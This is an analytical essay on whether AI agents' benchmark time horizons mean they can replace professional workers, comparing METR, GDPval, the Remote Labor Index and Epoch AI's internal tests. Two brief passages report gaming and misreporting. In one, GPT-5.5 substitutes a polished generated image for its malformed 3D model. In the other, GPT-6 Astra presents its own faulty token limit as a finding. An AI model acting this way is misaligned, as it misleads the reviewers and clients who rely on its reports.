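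Epoch AI gives the example of chess programs from the early 1990s. By a rough calculation that converts chess ratings into human time, these programs had time horizons of hours or even days, but nobody would have expected them to do a day's office work. Epoch AI adds that, by some measures, only about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely, and software makes up an even smaller share.

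Even for software engineers, the benchmark tasks don't fully match the job. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, points out that the job may include overseeing projects for months or years (Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*). Second Thoughts adds that METR's tasks don't seem to require searching a large company's internal network for missing facts.

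### Context and bundled work

METR's maintainers fixed issues in their own repository 5 to 18 times faster than contractors did. The advantage is probably smaller on longer tasks, but an insider may still finish a task that takes a contractor eight hours in much less time.

Context also makes it hard to separate one task from the next. Epoch AI asks why people still write their own emails when most take less than an hour and AI can write a reasonable one in seconds. The essay's author looked through a year of received emails for the obstacles:

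- To reply to an email about a possible job, the AI would have to know whether the author was interested and when the author was free.
- To follow up on a project, it would have to know what the author and the sender had said in an earlier conversation.
- To advise someone who wanted to do similar research, it would have to know how Epoch AI works on the inside.

An AI can write an email, but deciding what to write depends on the rest of the sender's job. Epoch AI calls such tasks bundled. It is easy to give the AI access to a calendar, but giving it access to what people said in person would mean recording their conversations, which raises privacy problems and would require a change in social norms.

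It also gives a reason not to treat every job as a sum of separable tasks. If that were right, an AI that could do any one-second task could automate the whole economy, because all longer work can be divided into seconds. This is absurd, since whoever did one second of a job would need to know what had happened in all the others. It would also be hard to tell which second had caused a failure.

Lee describes further connections between tasks. It may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change during the work, and people may disagree afterward about whether the result was good. Professionals are paid partly to deal with these problems, but someone else has already dealt with them by the time a task reaches a benchmark.

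Albanie proposes giving agents the documents and histories that employees have. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, found that models did better with more context. But access to the material isn't always enough. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work, it asked Claude Fable 5.1 to design a graphic and gave it many examples of the organization's style. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the model crammed in too much information, while one of Epoch AI's designers made a clean, simple chart. Documents also can't contain a decision that nobody has made yet, such as whether the author wants the job in the email.

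### Is 50% enough?

Marcus wrote his essay after METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Some commentators worried that the model had "broken" the chart by solving nearly everything in the benchmark. Marcus replied that this was true only at a 50% success threshold, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%. He considers reliability the main problem with generative AI and argues that a chart based on 50% success doesn't address it. Epoch AI similarly notes that real tasks often require success rates of 95% or higher.

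METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, which is several times shorter than the 50% horizon but has grown at about the same rate. METR can't yet measure horizons at even higher success rates, but it expects them to follow a similar trend. If that's right, agents will eventually become highly reliable.

A commenter on Marcus's essay observed that the required success rate depends on what happens to the failures. A 50% success rate can be very valuable if a person checks everything before anyone uses it, because they can keep the successes and discard the rest. For work that goes straight to a customer, the commenter would consider 50% a disaster and want between 95% and 99.9%. Marcus's argument is therefore strongest for professionals whose work nobody else checks. For other professionals, its strength depends on how much effort the checking takes.

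### What a successful task really costs

Suppose a contractor paid $100 an hour takes eight hours to do a task, which costs $800. An agent's run costs $50 and succeeds half the time, and a reviewer, also paid $100 an hour, needs an hour to judge the result. That review time is plausible. According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, experts took about an hour to grade each GDPval question, and the tasks take people four to seven hours on average.

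If the agent fails, the contractor does the task from scratch. The average cost per task is $50 for the run, $100 for the review and $400 (half of $800) for redoing failures, or $550 in total. The agent saves $250 per task.

More generally, let W be the cost of having a person do the task, A the cost of the agent's run, R the cost of the review and p the agent's success rate. The agent saves money when

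pW > A + R

In the example, it breaks even at a success rate of about 19%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Case | Run and review | Average cost of redoing failures | Total | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $150 | $400 | $550 | $800 |
| The agent succeeds 80% of the time | $150 | $160 | $310 | $800 |
| The review takes four hours | $450 | $400 | $850 | $800 |
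| An insider could do the task in two hours | $150 | $100 | $250 | $200 |

The agent in the last row is as capable as the one in the first, but the company loses money by using it. An agent that competes with an insider instead of a contractor has to succeed 75% of the time to break even.

The example also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. If the reviewer misses one in ten, 5% of all tasks go out with an undetected fault, and the saving disappears once each fault costs more than $5,800. TechRadar reports that agents at OpenAI often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

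Agents' failures tend to repeat, which weakens another reply to the reliability objection, that agents are cheap enough to try again. Suppose an agent, like the GPT-5 agent near its time horizon, always solves a third of tasks and never solves another third. Suppose also that it succeeds on half of its runs on the rest. Its overall success rate is 50%, but after one failure, a second run has only a one in six chance of success. A second run and review would cost $150 and save an average of only $133.

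Retrying does save money if a free automatic test can reject the failures. The reviewer then looks only at runs that pass, so the second attempt costs an average of $67 and still saves $133. Cheap retries are therefore most useful for code with good tests, and much less useful for a legal memo that someone has to read each time.

More than 80% of successful runs in METR's 2025 paper cost less than a tenth of an expert's pay. Some current runs are even cheaper. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails, and it succeeded in 58 of 63 runs for a total of $75, or about $1.30 per success. Costs also vary greatly between models. According to OpenAI, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra outperformed Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the estimated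 cost per task.

Even when each run has a low price, people who delegate a lot can spend a great deal. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's agent usage was worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026. At the $143.61 an hour that METR assumed for an expert in 2025, this would buy almost 17 hours of human work. The $2,400 covers many runs and is not what the computing costs OpenAI.

### Tests built on paid work

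Matching a contractor baseline supports the fairly modest claim that an agent can do what a skilled stranger can do from written instructions. Freelance work is the fairest test of this claim because the freelancer is usually a stranger to the client's business, works from a brief and hands over a finished product. The client has already separated the project from the rest of the business and put a price on it. If an agent fails with the same brief and files, a lack of insider knowledge is a weak explanation.

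SWE-Lancer is the freelance benchmark closest to METR's field. Kwa and colleagues describe it as 1,400 software engineering tasks from the freelance platform Upwork, with real payouts totaling more than $1 million. SWE-Lancer reports an "earn rate" based on those payouts. METR found no significant correlation between a task's price and the success of OpenAI's o1, which surprised its researchers because the required skills seemed close to those in HCAST. Price evidently can't replace human time as a measure of difficulty, and METR advises against using it to calculate a "task value horizon".

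*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, covers a much wider range of work. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's 240 projects come from 358 Upwork freelancers, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and their own finished work. The projects took them a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

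At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects, as judged by a panel of 40 people (Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). The highest rate in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* is 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. An earlier figure of 16.1% covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). Marcus had guessed that Mythos, a different model, would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%. Fable 5's score is between those two figures.

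Part of the rise comes from better scaffolds. Agents can now operate graphical programs on a full desktop, and a second agent criticizes each piece of work before submission.

The index also gives evidence on several premises of the replacement inference:

- **Hours as a measure of difficulty.** Agents do no worse on projects that took people longer, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that it couldn't calculate a meaningful time horizon. Current models finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.
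- **Cheap checking.** An AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator in place of a view of its malformed 3D model. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in the right software.
- **Cheap runs.** Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the median project paid the freelancer $200. If every run used its full budget, each acceptable project would cost about $950, compared with an average price of $633. Most runs cost less than the limit, so this is an upper bound, but it doesn't include the review.

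The comparison is harsh on agents in one way, because the human work meets the standard by selection. From an initial 550 projects, the index includes only those that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. Freelancers don't satisfy every client, and we don't know how often a second freelancer with the same brief would match the first. Hiring second freelancers for some of the projects would provide a human rate to compare with the 15.8%. But the index is also easier than ordinary freelancing, because it excludes projects that require direct contact with the client. It covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work.

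GDPval tests models on tasks from regular professions instead of freelance projects. Patwardhan and colleagues based it on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. Other experts graded the results without knowing which came from a model. When GDPval launched in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the human experts, and OpenAI's models had gone from winning roughly 10% of comparisons to 35% in a year, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Models lost more often because of poor formatting or missed instructions than because of factual errors.

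OpenAI now uses GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than the model it replaced. The gain shows improvement from one model to the next, but not how close either is to experts on these assignments.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out within about a month of each other, yet the best models nearly matched professionals on GDPval and failed almost completely on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks are shorter and consist largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects call for video, audio or 3D design. Both benchmarks supply the context a worker needs, so missing context can't explain the gap in results. An agent can evidently nearly match an expert in one kind of self-contained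 work and fall far short of a freelancer in another.

Other tests make the agent find its own context. The research firm SemiAnalysis criticizes GDPval for putting every detail in the prompt when gathering context is a large part of most jobs. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scores 12% across 11 high-value fields on the firm's own benchmark. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a finance task in which the agent has to search about 2,000 files from a mock company takeover, and reports that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The tasks may also be harder in other ways, so the need to find context may not fully explain the low scores.

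Epoch AI's tests on its own work come closest to showing whether an agent could replace a particular employee. Hong and colleagues found that the best models met 65% of the standards Epoch AI would apply to its staff, but every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented this as a finding about the models being tested. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard in a later round.

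The 65% excludes a basic chart-making task that Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. But as One Useful Thing points out, a job consists of many tasks, and AI that takes over one or more of them changes a person's work without replacing the whole job.

### Does the trend matter more than the level?

The best reply to all these objections is that they concern the current level of AI, and the trend matters more. Epoch AI, despite its criticisms, considers the doubling time more important than the horizon itself. Kwa and colleagues calculated that even if their horizons were ten times too long, in under a decade agents would still be able to do many software tasks that take people days or weeks. At the current doubling time of about 110 days, a tenfold error would delay each milestone by only about a year.

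Results outside software give this reply some support. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in about eight months. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, although the doubling time was about 20 months for self-driving cars and two to six months for software and math.

Marcus compares such extrapolations to expecting a baby that doubles its weight in four months to keep doubling until college. He expects limits from energy and chips, or from training methods that work best where a program can check the answer. METR answers that it has seen no evidence that growth in time horizons is slowing. That is a good reason to expect more growth in the near term, but only weak evidence that the growth will last several more years.

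The trend supports the claim that agents may be able to do a professional's work before long, but it doesn't validate the original inference that an agent with an eight-hour horizon can do it today. Because a job requires many skills, the one that improves most slowly may determine when an agent can take over the whole job. METR similarly notes that the date when AI could automate the whole economy will probably depend on the last skills it acquires.

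### Could an agent learn the job like a new employee?

If an agent could learn a job as people do, its lack of context would be temporary. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this might happen at a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, because new hires begin to finish onboarding at around that point. From 27 hours in November 2026, the 50% horizon would reach one month in about September 2027 if it doubled every 110 days. The 80% horizon would reach one month seven to nine months later if it is still four to six times shorter.

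Kwa and colleagues also cite Richard Ngo, who argued that a "one-month AGI" would have to be better than people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. His argument is persuasive largely because his definition covers most tasks of every kind. Many month-long tasks involve learning about an unfamiliar organization, so a system that met his definition could almost certainly do that.

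As Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, METR's horizon covers only software and research, so it is a much weaker standard. An agent could reach a one-month horizon by building very large programs from complete specifications. It would have to keep track of its own work for a long time, which is part of what a new employee does. But it would not need to work out which colleague to ask, notice that a manager disliked its last report or discover that the written procedure is out of date.

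The agent would also have to keep what it learned. In a benchmark, each run starts from a fresh copy that has nothing from earlier runs. An employee's first month is valuable mostly because they use what they learned in the months after it. Agents might keep notes, or their developers might train them further on the company's work. If either worked, the company could make many copies of one well-informed agent. Some learning would still take as long as it takes people. However fast the agent worked, it couldn't see how the company handles its annual budget until the company next did it.

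To test the argument, researchers could have an agent work on one real project for several weeks, with access to the project's staff and past discussions. They would give it a series of issues in random order, and for each issue they would also run a fresh copy of the agent with only the project's files. Maintainers would grade both solutions without knowing which was which, and newly hired engineers would work through similar issues for comparison.

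The argument would gain support if the experienced agent steadily increased its lead over the fresh copies, at about the rate the new engineers improved, and did so on issues that depend on unwritten knowledge. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with several models to see whether those with longer time horizons learn more on the job. If an agent with a one-month horizon did no better in its fourth week than in its first, it would still be comparable to a contractor on the first day, even if it could complete long tasks.
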